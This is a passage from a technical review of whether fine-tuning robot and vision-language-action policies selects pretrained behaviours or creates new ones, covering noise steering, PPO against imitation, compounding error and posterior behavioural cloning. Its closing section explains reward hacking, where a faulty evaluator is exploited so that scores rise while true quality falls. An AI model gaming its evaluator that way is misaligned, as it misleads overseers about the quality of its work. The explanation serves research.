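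### Success in the kitchen from a policy that never succeeded

Longhini and colleagues' kitchen experiment looks at first like a clear case of new behaviour. A simulated arm can open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and flip a light switch, and it succeeds if it completes any three of these subtasks in one episode. The pretrained policy scored 0.00. Its rollouts contained some pairs of subtasks, such as the kettle followed by the burner, but never three. None of the sequences they list includes the light switch.

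Residual correction and the second version of DPPO succeeded in every episode after fine-tuning. Ordinary DPPO averaged a 56% success rate, which varied widely between runs. Noise steering reached 99%, even though the policy's weights stayed frozen. In successful episodes, every method moved the kettle, turned on the burner and flipped the light switch, in that order.

The steering result shows that the frozen network could already produce the movements for all three subtasks if it received suitable noise at each moment. The zero therefore reflects how rarely random noise produced the behaviour. Longhini and colleagues similarly say that steering is limited by what the pretrained policy can express. If the steering network is removed, the robot goes back to its original behaviour. The behaviour may even have been in the training data, since the demonstrations covered various combinations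 of subtasks and excluded only the full set of four.

A policy that scores zero may also still succeed on rare occasions. Each evaluation used 1,024 episodes, and a policy that succeeded once in 350 would have about a 5% chance of failing in all of them. The real rate may have been far lower, however, for the same reason as in the earlier example of 20 successive choices. An episode lasts up to 280 steps and the policy plans four steps at a time, which gives about 70 choices of noise. If half of the possible noise vectors were suitable at each choice, and the choices were independent, random noise would be suitable every time in only about one episode in $10^{21}$.

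The behaviour is new in the sense that the policy with its steering network does something the pretrained policy essentially never did. But none of the pretrained weights changed, so the ability to carry out each movement must have come from pretraining, and fine-tuning added the knowledge of which movement to make when. The steering network may also produce noise that random sampling would rarely draw, but Longhini and colleagues do not report how unusual the noise was in this task.

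In another test, they locked one leg joint of a simulated four-legged robot, and the pretrained policy then reached one of four goals in only 5% of episodes. Training noise steering under the same fault, with the policy's weights frozen, raised this to 98%, though the robot always went to the same goal. Someone who did not know the weights were frozen could easily mistake this for a newly learned gait.

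### Reinforcement learning of VLAs compared with imitation

Vision-language-action models allow a different kind of test, because researchers can change the objects, the scene and the robot's starting position after training. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used OpenVLA, an open-source model that divides each action component into 256 buckets. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and place it in or on a receptacle. They first gave the model 140 demonstrations of the task. They then trained one version by imitation on 16,000 demonstrations from a motion-planning program, since adding more did not help, and another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The second version received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing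 it.

The two versions did about equally well under the training conditions, but the PPO version did 42.6% better with unseen objects and tables. It also tried again if a grasp failed or the object moved during the episode, while the imitation version carried on despite the error. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, which probably contained no such cases. The PPO version's trajectories covered more of the workspace and a wider range of gripper angles, but they came from training and so included its exploration.

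Recovery seems to be a new behaviour because no one demonstrated it for the task, but Liu and colleagues do not show how often the model already retried a failed grasp before PPO. They compared the PPO version with the imitation version, not with the model from which PPO started. OpenVLA also sees only the current image and has no memory of earlier attempts. After a missed grasp, it sees an object on the table and a gripper nearby, and the ordinary response is to reach for the object again. PPO may have extended that response to positions that the planner's demonstrations never visited, which is a simpler explanation than a new skill.

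The study also tested DPO, using trajectory preferences derived from the rewards, but PPO outperformed it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the sparse reward made trajectories hard to rank, and that the recorded data differed from what the robot encountered when it acted. PPO's gains are therefore evidence about the effect of practice in the environment rather than preference training alone.

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison and separated the kinds of change. They also tried starting PPO from the imitation model, and pulling PPO towards the imitation model with a KL penalty early in training. These are the success rates:

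| Training | Familiar conditions | New positions and movements | New objects and instructions | New appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 82% | 46% | 60% | 74% |
| PPO, 2 million steps | 92% | 82% | 75% | 76% |
| PPO from the imitation model, 1 million steps | 87% | 51% | 69% | 78% |
| PPO with early KL penalty, 1 million steps | 93% | 79% | 76% | 76% |

PPO's advantage was greatest where the robot had to move differently, and almost absent where only the appearance of the scene changed. Starting from the imitation model helped little with new movements. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that fitting the demonstrations closely makes a model harder to change, which agrees with the selection view that the starting policy limits what fine-tuning can achieve.

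The KL penalty halved the practice needed to reach the same average performance in new conditions. This could mean that PPO was mostly drawing on demonstrated behaviour, but the imitation model succeeded in only 46% of the tests with new positions and movements, against 79% for the policy trained with the penalty. The penalty was at full strength for the first 100,000 steps and gone by 300,000. When Poyarkov and colleagues kept it on throughout, average success in new conditions was 75%, against 77% with the temporary penalty. Like FKPD, they used the order $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which leaves the policy fairly free to add new actions. Some of their results come from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

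Two systems combine reinforcement learning with continued imitation, which makes it hard to tell whether fine-tuning selects existing behaviours or invents new ones. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025), a model that began with 10 demonstrations per task reached an average success rate of 93%, compared with 70% for imitation of 10 demonstrations and 89% for imitation of 100. Its trajectories were also shorter than those of the 10-demonstration imitation model, which the paper presents as a sign that reinforcement learning may find better strategies than the demonstrators used. However, the policy could also have shortened its trajectories by repeating the quickest of its own successes. PPO without the imitation term collapsed on about half of the tasks, so the policy's existing behaviour was important for learning.

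In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on eight real-robot tasks, including hitting a pool ball into a pocket and putting a flower into a wine bottle. After an average of 19 minutes of online data, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials of every task. At each decision, the VLA proposes several action sequences, a small second network suggests a limited edit to each, and a learned value function chooses the best of the originals and the edited versions. Choosing among the VLA's own proposals is selection. The edits can go beyond this, because the VLA also trains on the actions the robot carried out, so later edits start from a policy that has already changed.

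However, some of the behaviour behind the policies' high final reliability came from human demonstrations and corrections. Where the VLA could not do a task reasonably well, Dong and colleagues first trained it on demonstrations until it succeeded about 40% of the time. A person could also take over during training and supply the correct movement.

PPO training does not always improve performance under new conditions. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports training π0.5 with PPO in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with rewards only for success on the training instructions and scenes. The policy could try new movements, but its scores on all of the paper's "Swap" and "Task" tests stayed within 4 points of their starting values. Changing the data used in the earlier imitation stage produced improvements that largely survived the same PPO training. Liu and colleagues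 had varied the tables, objects and positions during PPO, which may explain why their policy learned to handle changes and this one did not.

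## Where embodied control differs from language modelling

The superficial alignment hypothesis assumes a model that was trained on a large share of human writing and can already produce most of what a user might want. A robot or game policy is pretrained on much narrower data, and each of its actions changes what it observes next. These differences affect how much preference fine-tuning can achieve by only selecting among pretrained behaviours.

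### Breadth of the pretraining data

A language model can take on an assistant's style because the web contains plenty of writing in that style. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) reports that the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, and cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. No comparable public stock of robot data exists. Such data usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through the task, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that people wrote web text for their own purposes, whereas a record of contact, failure and recovery does not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator.

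*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimated that Open X-Embodiment, a large pooled set of robot demonstrations, held about 1/200,000 as many tokens as a large language-model corpus. Robot datasets have grown since then. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists about 10,000 hours of data for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and 20,000 for LingBot-VLA. *PrimeSim* (2026) combines 30,110 hours from 22 robot platforms. The *Bleeding Edge* agent learned from nearly as many hours as π0, but all of them came from one video game.

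Some companies now record people instead of robots. Xiaomi (2026) pretrained a model on 100,000 hours of movements people made with handheld grippers in more than 1,700 settings. Generalist's *GEN-1*, a company post from April 2026, reports half a million hours, collected with wearable devices. Dyna Robotics (2026) claims over a million hours of first-person video. O'Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026) reports that Nvidia has a collection of about the same size and has released a tenth of it. For a rough comparison, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about a billion hours to read 20 trillion tokens.

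Token counts can hide the gap between robot and language data. *RoboHarness* (2026) notes that LingBot-VA was pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens, close to the scale of a language corpus, but the data came from about 16,000 hours of robot work. Most robot tokens encode images. The robot recordings behind *Being-H0.5* (2026), for example, contain 45.7 billion visual tokens and only 30 million text tokens.

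Hours are also a poor measure of variety. Xiaomi's recordings cover a little over 260 tasks, or about 400 hours per task. Recordings of people also lack the joint torques and exact motor limits of any particular robot, as O'Shei explains. A person might present a knife's handle with a turn of the wrist that the robot's wrist cannot make.

Embodied policies are pretrained on narrower data than language models, so they are more likely to lack the behaviour a reviewer wants. This difference is one of degree, though, and it is shrinking. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports that success in unfamiliar settings rose from about 25% to 75% as Xiaomi increased the training data.

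### Errors that compound

Suppose the knife robot grips the handle a few millimetres too far back, so that the knife tilts. If no demonstrator ever tilted it that way, the policy has to extrapolate, and its next movement may tilt the knife further. A language model's mistakes can also affect later tokens, because it takes its own earlier output as input, but a slightly odd word usually leaves the text similar to the model's training data.

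The standard bound on this compounding error comes from a simple count. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy makes an error at any one step while it is still in situations the demonstrator visited, and assume that it never recovers from an error. The probability that it is off course at step $t$ is then at most $t\varepsilon$. Over a task of $H$ steps, the expected number of steps spent off course is at most

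$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} t\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, this gives about 20 steps off course in a 200-step task and about 80 in a 400-step task, so doubling the task's length quadruples the number of steps off course.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, restate an earlier result that expresses the loss in terms of the number of demonstrations $T$. If the task has $S$ possible states and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the cloned policy's expected total reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

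$$\frac{H^2 S \log T}{T}$$

up to a constant factor. In the worst case, no method that learns from the demonstrations alone can do better, apart from the logarithm.

The problem can be far worse when actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study systems in which disturbances die out exponentially fast. They prove that for some tasks in such systems, a smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in use than on the demonstrator's own states, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. With discrete actions, errors grow at most polynomially with task length, and in some settings they don't grow with it. A policy choosing among discrete options can match the demonstrator exactly most of the time, whereas a continuous action is nearly always slightly off. If each step enlarged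 a deviation by 5%, an error of 0.01 mm would reach about 17 cm after 200 steps.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator. The correction that stabilises one system destabilises the other, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell which system the policy is controlling. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either demonstrator.

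In their simulations of such a system, ordinary cloning with a squared-error loss drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and executing four or eight predicted actions at a time improved it further. A policy that did nothing made larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy, because the system settled by itself.

The theorem concerns specially constructed tasks, and many current robot policies have features, such as action chunks and diffusion, that can avoid the exponential growth in error. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that ordinary cloning avoids it if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the system itself can be unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid it.

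A small change in action probabilities during preference fine-tuning can take the policy into situations that the demonstrations never covered. Its behaviour there may look new even if it is mathematically a reweighting of the pretrained policy. Reviewers did not choose that behaviour unless their comparisons included such situations. Language-model agents that browse websites or run programs face a similar problem, so the difference is greatest between robots and chatbots that write a single reply.

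Good predictions on recorded data also do not guarantee good control. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a LessWrong post by an engineering student, describes training a vision-language-action (VLA) model on simulated household tasks. Prediction error on held-out demonstrations kept falling, but the robot mostly jittered in place. The model had learned to predict the next action by continuing the motion implied by the joint positions, so it never learned to start moving. The team fixed this by hiding the joint positions for part of training, which forced the model to rely on the camera images. This is an informal account of a weak system, which scored 1.78% in the competition it entered.

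### Blending two valid motions

A language model chooses one token at a time, and no token lies halfway between "left" and "right". But motor commands can be averaged, sometimes with harmful results. This problem affects single-action policies, and it can also appear in a policy that represents each motion correctly.

With temporal ensembling, the policy makes a new plan at every step and the robot carries out the average of the overlapping plans. If one plan goes left of a table and the next goes right, the robot may head straight for the table. The team in the LessWrong post instead had the robot carry out 50 planned actions before planning again, and success on navigation tasks rose from roughly 30% to 100%. The post attributes the earlier failures mainly to the model's lack of memory, which made it constantly reconsider its plan. But the change removed both the averaging and the constant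 replanning, so the result does not show which caused the failures.

Blending also matters during fine-tuning. A policy with separate modes can make handle-first more likely and blade-first less likely without ever holding the knife sideways. A policy that outputs a single wrist angle may have to pass through the sideways position as training gradually changes the angle. Some blends are useful, though. A robot that has learned to hand over a knife at two heights may manage a height between them, which would be a new behaviour built from familiar ones.

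Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion and action chunking help even when the demonstrator always acts in the same way. A policy's success is therefore not evidence that it has several modes to choose from, and the same is true of Pan and colleagues' flow policies.

### Choosing a behaviour and carrying it out

A chatbot that people want to be more polite can almost certainly write a polite sentence already. A robot may choose the right motion and still drop the knife. If $p_m$ is the probability that a policy attempts mode $m$, and $q_m$ is its success rate when it does, its overall success rate is

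$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_m p_m q_m$$

Suppose the robot attempts a handle-first handover in 60% of rollouts and completes half of those attempts, so it hands over the knife correctly 30% of the time. Mode selection can raise this to at most 50%, by making every attempt handle-first. Any further gain requires better execution, meaning a higher $q_m$.

Generalist's results show how much execution can vary between policies. Its post compares three models on tasks where the outcome was a matter of skill more than style:

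| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 used only about an hour of robot data for each task. It folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0, and Generalist says it can work faster than its demonstrations. These results come from the company's own tests. GEN-1 also had more pretraining data, more compute and new post-training methods, including reinforcement learning, than GEN-0, so the results cannot show how much of the gain came from fine-tuning.

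More demonstrations can also improve execution. ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports Xiaomi's results on four tasks, including loading laundry and refilling a printer. Xiaomi's model averaged 75% success with under 10 hours of demonstrations per task and 85% with about 40 hours. With the same increase, π0.5 improved from 40% to 53%. A demonstration shows the robot how to move, whereas a preference label only records which of two attempts was better. Labels can therefore improve skill only if the attempts differ in quality.

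Defenders of the selection view can reply that attempts often differ. If the robot places its fingers a little differently each time and some placements work, making those placements more common raises $q_m$ without adding a new movement. But if it always closes the gripper a centimetre short of this particular knife, there is no good attempt to select. If repeated runs from the same starting position sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, that suggests selection might help, though some of the variation may come from the physical world rather than the policy.

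Language models have the same problem in subjects such as mathematics, where fine-tuning reduced reasoning errors as well as formatting errors. The contrast between embodied control and language modelling therefore depends partly on whether a preference concerns style or skill. Robot preferences more often involve skill because even a stylistic choice, such as which end of a knife to offer, requires a precise movement.

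### The weak counterpart of prompting

The URIAL experiment showed that a prompt alone could make a base language model answer much like an assistant. The same test for a robot would be to request the wanted behaviour in words, without changing the weights. Many VLAs accept instructions, but they follow them too unreliably for a failure to show that the behaviour is missing.

Dalal, Patel and colleagues, in *Training VLAs with Vision-Language Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, tested policies on altered versions of the simulated household tasks in LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 86.5% to 95.2% of attempts on the four standard sets of tasks. It succeeded in 74.4% with reworded instructions and failed every time when the researchers swapped the positions of objects. In one such test, a policy trained only on actions repeated the motion it had memorised,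 even though the plate it was supposed to use had moved.

Asking a VLA what it is about to do is not much more reliable. Dalal and colleagues compared the direction of movement in each model's verbal answer with the direction of its next action. For MolmoAct, the two agreed only 15.5% of the time, about the rate expected from choosing at random among six directions. A VLA's verbal answers are therefore poor evidence of what it can do.

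A demonstration can serve as a prompt instead. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model with 30 seconds of memory that infers the task from a short recording of a person doing it. According to gmagazine, the recordings last 3 to 12 seconds, and the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten simple tasks. Ten small updates to the weights, using five minutes of data per task, raised this to 83%. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* reports that the one-shot version leaves the weights unchanged, and that Generalist compares the process more to reminding the robot of something than to teaching it something new.

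Prompting GEN-1.5 with a person's demonstration is the closest robot counterpart to URIAL, but it is weaker evidence for selection. URIAL's three example answers showed the general style of a reply without answering the test questions. GEN-1.5's prompt shows the task the robot has to do, so part of the behaviour may come from the prompt. The model must still convert the person's movements into its own, which it can only have learned to do in pretraining. Noise steering also leaves the policy's weights unchanged, and it avoids this problem because it uses no demonstration, though it needs a reward and a trained steering network.

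### Two kinds of pretraining in one model

A VLA learns first from web images and text, then from robot demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that removing web data from π0.5's training had little effect on familiar household tasks but reduced success with unseen object categories. Web data can help a robot recognise a bread knife but does not specify how hard to grip it.

Training on actions can erode the knowledge a model gained from web data. Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, measured this in OpenVLA. A simulated arm had to put a carrot on the board whose picture matched the instruction, such as a yield sign or an odd number. They chose a carrot because the arm could grasp it every time, so errors would reflect a failure to understand the picture. They also showed the original vision-language model the same scenes and asked it where the right board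 was. Finally, they tested a remedy, labelled "alignment" in the table, that keeps OpenVLA's internal image representations similar to those of a separate, frozen vision model.

| Picture on the board | Original model | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% | 48% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% | 42% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% | 29% |
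| Weather icon | 62% | 32% | 27% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% | 28% |
| Arrow | 47% | 26% | 24% |
| Public-information sign | 62% | 24% | 30% |

OpenVLA lost much of its knowledge of signs and symbols but kept its knowledge of colours, probably because robot demonstrations often depend on colour. The question offered three positions for the board, and if each scene also had three boards, OpenVLA did no better than chance on the last five kinds of picture. The comparison is not exact, because the other model answered in words and OpenVLA had to act.

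Dalal and colleagues trained a small vision-language model to be a robot policy and tested it during training on GQA, a set of questions about images. Its accuracy fell from 36.4% to 13.5% after 2,500 steps and to 2.3% after 10,000, even though they updated only a small set of added weights and the part that outputs actions.

These scores probably overstate how much knowledge disappeared. GQA includes many yes-or-no questions, so a model that guessed would score well above 2.3%. The policy may have stopped answering in words while keeping some of the knowledge. Kachaev and colleagues found a much smaller loss when they trained a simple classifier to recognise objects from OpenVLA's internal representations. The classifier's accuracy was 79.9% before OpenVLA was fine-tuned on a task and 77.5% afterwards. The two studies used different models and tests, but together they suggest that some of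 the knowledge that seems lost is still in the network.

How well freezing the pretrained weights works as a remedy depends on the design. When Kachaev and colleagues froze OpenVLA's image encoder during fine-tuning, the success rate fell to between 1% and 5% in all their tests. Dalal and colleagues used a different design, in which they froze the whole vision-language model and trained only the action part. That policy succeeded in 84.5% to 89.6% of attempts on the standard LIBERO tasks but failed whenever objects had swapped places.

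Aligning the image representations worked better. It raised average success from 53% to 61% with unfamiliar objects and instructions, from 66% to 72% with visual changes, and from 33% to 39% with new positions and movements. As the table shows, it did not restore most of the lost knowledge of symbols.

Dalal and colleagues used a stricter remedy, called anchoring. They ran a frozen copy of the original vision-language model alongside the policy and penalised differences between the two at every layer:

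$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{24} \sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \left\| H_\ell - H_\ell^{\text{frozen}} \right\|^2$$

Here $H_\ell$ contains the image and text representations at layer $\ell$, excluding the action positions. The anchored policy still scored 35.3% on GQA after 10,000 steps and succeeded in at least 97% of LIBERO's standard spatial tasks. Learning to act therefore does not require losing web knowledge. A KL penalty on actions might not give the same protection, because a policy can lose knowledge that does not affect its actions in the training tasks.

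The policy was also trained to name the direction in which it was about to move. Success with swapped objects rose from 6.0% with neither measure to 12.6% with anchoring alone and 24.4% with both. On a real robot, success rose from 20% to 25% and then 30%, but each policy had only 20 trials, so the first and last differ by just two successes.

Another approach, knowledge insulation, stops the action loss from changing the vision-language model and continues training that model on questions about images. Dalal and colleagues' own implementation did poorly with reworded instructions and swapped objects. Kachaev and colleagues' alignment method still slightly improved a version of π0.5 whose earlier training had used insulation. Insulation may work better in large-scale pretraining than in fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations.

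A robot policy can draw on both its demonstrations and the vision-language model it was built from, which makes it harder to decide what counts as a new behaviour. Suppose preference fine-tuning teaches a robot to keep a knife away from a tray with a "do not touch" sign. Even if no demonstration showed this, the original vision-language model may have learned what the sign means. The behaviour would then be new to the robot but based on existing knowledge. If action training had erased that knowledge, preference fine-tuning would have to rebuild it, and a few hundred comparison labels might not be enough.

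### Where the analogy holds

Pretrained representations are useful in both fields. Generalist pretrained GEN-1 without any robot data, yet about an hour of robot data was enough to adapt it to a new body and a new task. Dalal and colleagues measured how well a linear model could predict the correct action from each policy's internal representations. Predictions were most accurate for the policy with both anchoring and direction training, which had stayed close to the original model's representation of language.

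Small sets of comparisons can also be enough when the policy already produces the desired behaviour fairly often, as with the left jump pad and Vatsa and colleagues' block-pushing task.

Some pretrained policies also correct their own mistakes without demonstrations of such corrections. The LessWrong post describes a policy trained on 22 household tasks that backed away after a failed grasp, changed its position and tried again. According to the post, no demonstration contained such retries. Generalist reports that when GEN-1 lost its grip on a washer, it sometimes put the washer down to grasp it again and sometimes used its other hand. The company calls such behaviour well outside the training distribution, but outsiders cannot easily check this against half a million hours of recordings. Some retries may also occur simply because the scene after a missed grasp looks much like the scene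 before one, as has been suggested for OpenVLA.

Generalist adds that unplanned behaviour can be a liability as well as a strength, because users also care about what a robot should not do. Such behaviour means that a pretrained policy can do things none of its demonstrators did, so researchers who look for a behaviour only in the demonstrations may credit preference fine-tuning with something the policy could already do.

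## What it means for a behaviour to be missing from the pretrained policy

People who disagree about whether fine-tuning can produce a missing behaviour often mean different things by "missing". Suppose nobody has ever seen the knife robot put a knife in its sheath before handing it over. The invented figures for the robot gave this behaviour a probability of exactly zero, but someone who has only watched rollouts cannot know that. At least five situations could look the same:

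| Sense of "absent" | What it means for the sheath |
|---|---|
| Absent from the demonstrations | No recorded demonstrator sheathed the knife |
| Demonstrated but not learned | Some demonstrators did, but the trained policy does not |
| Possible but never sampled | The policy would do it about once in ten million rollouts |
| Absent as a sequence | The policy sheathes knives when tidying up and hands over other objects, but never does one after the other |
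| Out of reach of noise steering | No permitted starting noise makes the robot do it |

### Absent from the demonstrations, or not learned from them

A policy may be able to do something no demonstrator showed. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a diffusion policy on ten demonstrations of a real robot arm putting corn in a pot. When they replaced the corn with a banana, the policy picked up the banana in 2 of 20 attempts before any fine-tuning.

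The pretrained policy could already succeed with the banana about one time in ten, so a later success shows little about fine-tuning. If "absent" means absent from the demonstrations, any such success still counts as new, which makes it easy to conclude that fine-tuning produces new behaviour.

A behaviour can also be missing because the policy did not learn it, even though demonstrators showed it. In Zhang and colleagues' mirrored Push-T experiment, one of two pushing directions that were equally common in the demonstrations seems to have become rare rather than disappeared, so later training could still select it. If pretraining had lost it completely, preference labels on the policy's own rollouts would be unlikely to restore it, because no pair would include it. The selection view predicts that it would stay missing after fine-tuning, so its return would count against that view.

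### Posterior behavioural cloning

A small dataset can also miss something that the demonstrator sometimes does. Wagenmaker and colleagues studied how such gaps limit later reinforcement learning. They say that a policy $\pi$ achieves demonstrator action coverage with parameter $\gamma > 0$ if, for every state $s$, step $h$ and action $a$,

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) \ge \gamma\, \pi^\beta_h(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi^\beta$ is the demonstrator's policy. The policy may need up to $1/\gamma$ times as many samples as the demonstrator to show a given action. Suppose people sheathe the knife in 10% of handovers. A cloned policy with $\gamma = 0.02$ may do so in only 0.2%, so the behaviour appears about once in 500 rollouts instead of once in ten. The condition applies to everything the demonstrator does, so a policy that meets it also keeps offering the blade if the demonstrator did.

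Ordinary cloning can fail this condition completely. The proof uses a single choice among three actions. To illustrate it with the knife robot, suppose the demonstrator hands over a bare knife 96% of the time, sheathes it 2% of the time and wraps the blade in a cloth 2% of the time. In one workplace only sheathing the knife earns a reward, and in another only wrapping it does. With 16 demonstrations, there is a 52% chance that neither rare action appears. In that case, a policy that copies the recorded frequencies always hands over a bare knife and never earns a reward. Its rollouts are the same in both workplaces, so no number of them can reveal which action it should learn.

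In general, for any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/8, there are tasks in which a dataset of fewer than $1/(20\varepsilon)$ demonstrations has at least a 50% chance of causing this failure. Every policy restricted to the cloned policy's actions then earns an average reward more than $\varepsilon$ below the demonstrator's. The rule that zero stays zero applies here, and the zero comes from a gap in the data. Unlike the count-based policy in the proof, a neural network would not give the sheath a probability of exactly zero, but its $\gamma$ could be so small that fine-tuning never samples the action.

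Adding random actions would restore coverage, but the robot would then also act randomly in situations it had learned well, such as when its gripper is next to someone's fingers. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, a policy can keep cloning's performance guarantee only if it adds very little randomness. With so little randomness, the extra sampling needed grows almost in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

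Their remedy, posterior behavioural cloning (PostBC), adds variety mainly where the data leave doubt. It begins by treating every possible demonstrator as equally likely, updates this assumption on the recorded data, and averages over the demonstrators that could have produced them. If the data contain $N(s)$ visits to a state and the demonstrator took action $a$ in $N(s,a)$ of them, the average is

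$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a) + 1}{N(s) + A}$$

where $A$ is the number of possible actions. With ten possible actions and 20 recorded handovers, none using the sheath, the sheath gets a probability of 1/30, or 3.3%. After 2,000 handovers without a sheath, it gets only 0.05%, because by then the demonstrator probably never uses one.

PostBC mixes a small amount of this distribution into the cloned policy, with a weight that depends on $A$ and the number of steps $H$. The mixture has the same bound on lost reward as cloning, up to a constant factor, and reaches a $\gamma$ of roughly $1/(A + H)$ for the demonstrator's rarer actions. With 10 actions and 20 steps, the policy would need about 30 times as many samples as the demonstrator, leaving out constants and logarithms. Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that no method with the same performance guarantee can raise $\gamma$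 much above $1/A$.

Nobody can count continuous robot actions in this way, so Wagenmaker and colleagues train an ensemble of networks, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations, and measure how much their predictions differ in each situation. They then train a diffusion policy on the demonstrated actions plus random noise, with more noise where the predictions differ more.

They tested this on three simulated tasks from the Robomimic benchmark and 16 kitchen tasks from LIBERO. Fine-tuning used a reward for success and no preference comparisons. The results below use best-of-N, in which the robot samples several actions at each step and carries out the one a learned value function rates highest. They trained the value function on 2,000 rollouts per task. "Uniform noise" means cloning with the same amount of added noise in every situation.

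| Task | Cloning, before | PostBC, before | Cloning, after | Uniform noise, after | PostBC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 71.0% | 69.7% | 68.1% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Can | 43.1% | 44.7% | 76.9% | 82.4% | 84.5% |
| Square | 17.9% | 18.1% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| 16 kitchen tasks | 22.2% | 23.5% | 36.3% | 47.6% | 63.4% |

PostBC started at about the same level as cloning but finished 27 points higher on the kitchen tasks. The gain on Square was within the margin of error. PostBC also helped DPPO, which changes the policy's weights, reach 75% success on Square with about half as many samples.

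On the real arm, best-of-N used 100 rollouts per task. With the corn, the cloned policy improved from 3 to 5 successes in 20 attempts, and the PostBC policy from 7 to 13. With the banana, the cloned policy improved from 2 to 10, and the PostBC policy from 4 to 16. The samples are small, but PostBC did better in both tasks.

Wagenmaker and colleagues then tested whether PostBC helps by collecting more informative rollouts or by offering better actions to choose from. On Lift, they used one policy to collect rollouts and another to supply candidate actions. When the cloned policy collected the rollouts and PostBC supplied the candidates, the success rate was 82.7%, about the same as using PostBC for both. Swapping the roles gave only 29.4%. The benefit therefore came from the wider choice of actions. This result favours the selection view because Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged and can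 only pick from actions the policy samples, so the gain depended on which actions pretraining had made available.

### Equal scores with different potential

*PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that a pretrained policy's success rate is a poor guide to what fine-tuning can achieve. The researchers used three kinds of demonstration to train a virtual robot to find an object, such as a bed, in an unfamiliar house. In one, people steered the robot to search for the object. In another, a planner with a full map took the shortest path to it. In the third, a program explored the house systematically until it detected the object, then went straight there.

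Reinforcement learning, with a reward only for success, started from versions of the three cloned policies that each succeeded about 48% of the time on a subset of the training scenes. Afterwards, in new scenes, the policy trained on human searches succeeded 66.1% of the time, the one trained on systematic exploration 51.3%, and the one trained on shortest paths 43.6%. Before reinforcement learning, the exploration policy had been slightly ahead of the human-trained one in new scenes.

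Shortest-path demonstrations contain no searching, because the planner always knew where the object was. After reinforcement learning, the shortest-path policy did well in the training scenes but poorly in new ones, which suggests it had learned those particular houses rather than how to search. This again favours the selection view, but it shows a limit of only one training procedure and doesn't prove that searching could never emerge.

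Ramrakhya and colleagues also selected new-scene episodes that the human-trained policy had failed. After reinforcement learning, that policy succeeded in 57.2% of them. The shortest-path policy started at 5.2% on the same episodes and reached only 34.8%. The human-trained policy's rise from zero does not by itself show new behaviour, because they chose episodes it had failed, and it had searched successfully in many others.

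Some abilities remained weak. Ramrakhya and colleagues report that in 21% of 592 failures by their best agent, the object was on another floor and the agent failed to navigate the stairs. They suggest that too few training episodes required it to change floors.

### Why literal support settles little

The strictest kind of absence is a probability of exactly zero, which is rare in a neural policy. Wahi (2026) makes this point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a paper on reward hacking, or raising a score by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. A softmax computes probabilities from exponentials, which are always above zero, so every token or action bucket keeps some probability unless developers exclude it when sampling. The densities in a Gaussian policy are also always above zero.

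A behaviour can be in a policy's support and still be too rare for anyone to see. Wahi concludes that whether a behaviour is literally in the support is usually the wrong distinction, and that weight updates can make an extremely unlikely behaviour practically accessible by redistributing probability. The paper reports no new language-model experiments, but this part of its argument is mathematical and doesn't need them.

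Selection alone can also make a rare behaviour common without changing the policy's support. In Wahi's numerical example, a faulty evaluator gives its highest score to a poor output with a base probability of 0.5%. Choosing the highest-scoring of a moderate number of samples raises average true quality from 0.31 to about 0.68. With 4,096 samples, however, the poor output is almost certain to be sampled and chosen, and average true quality falls to about 0.10.

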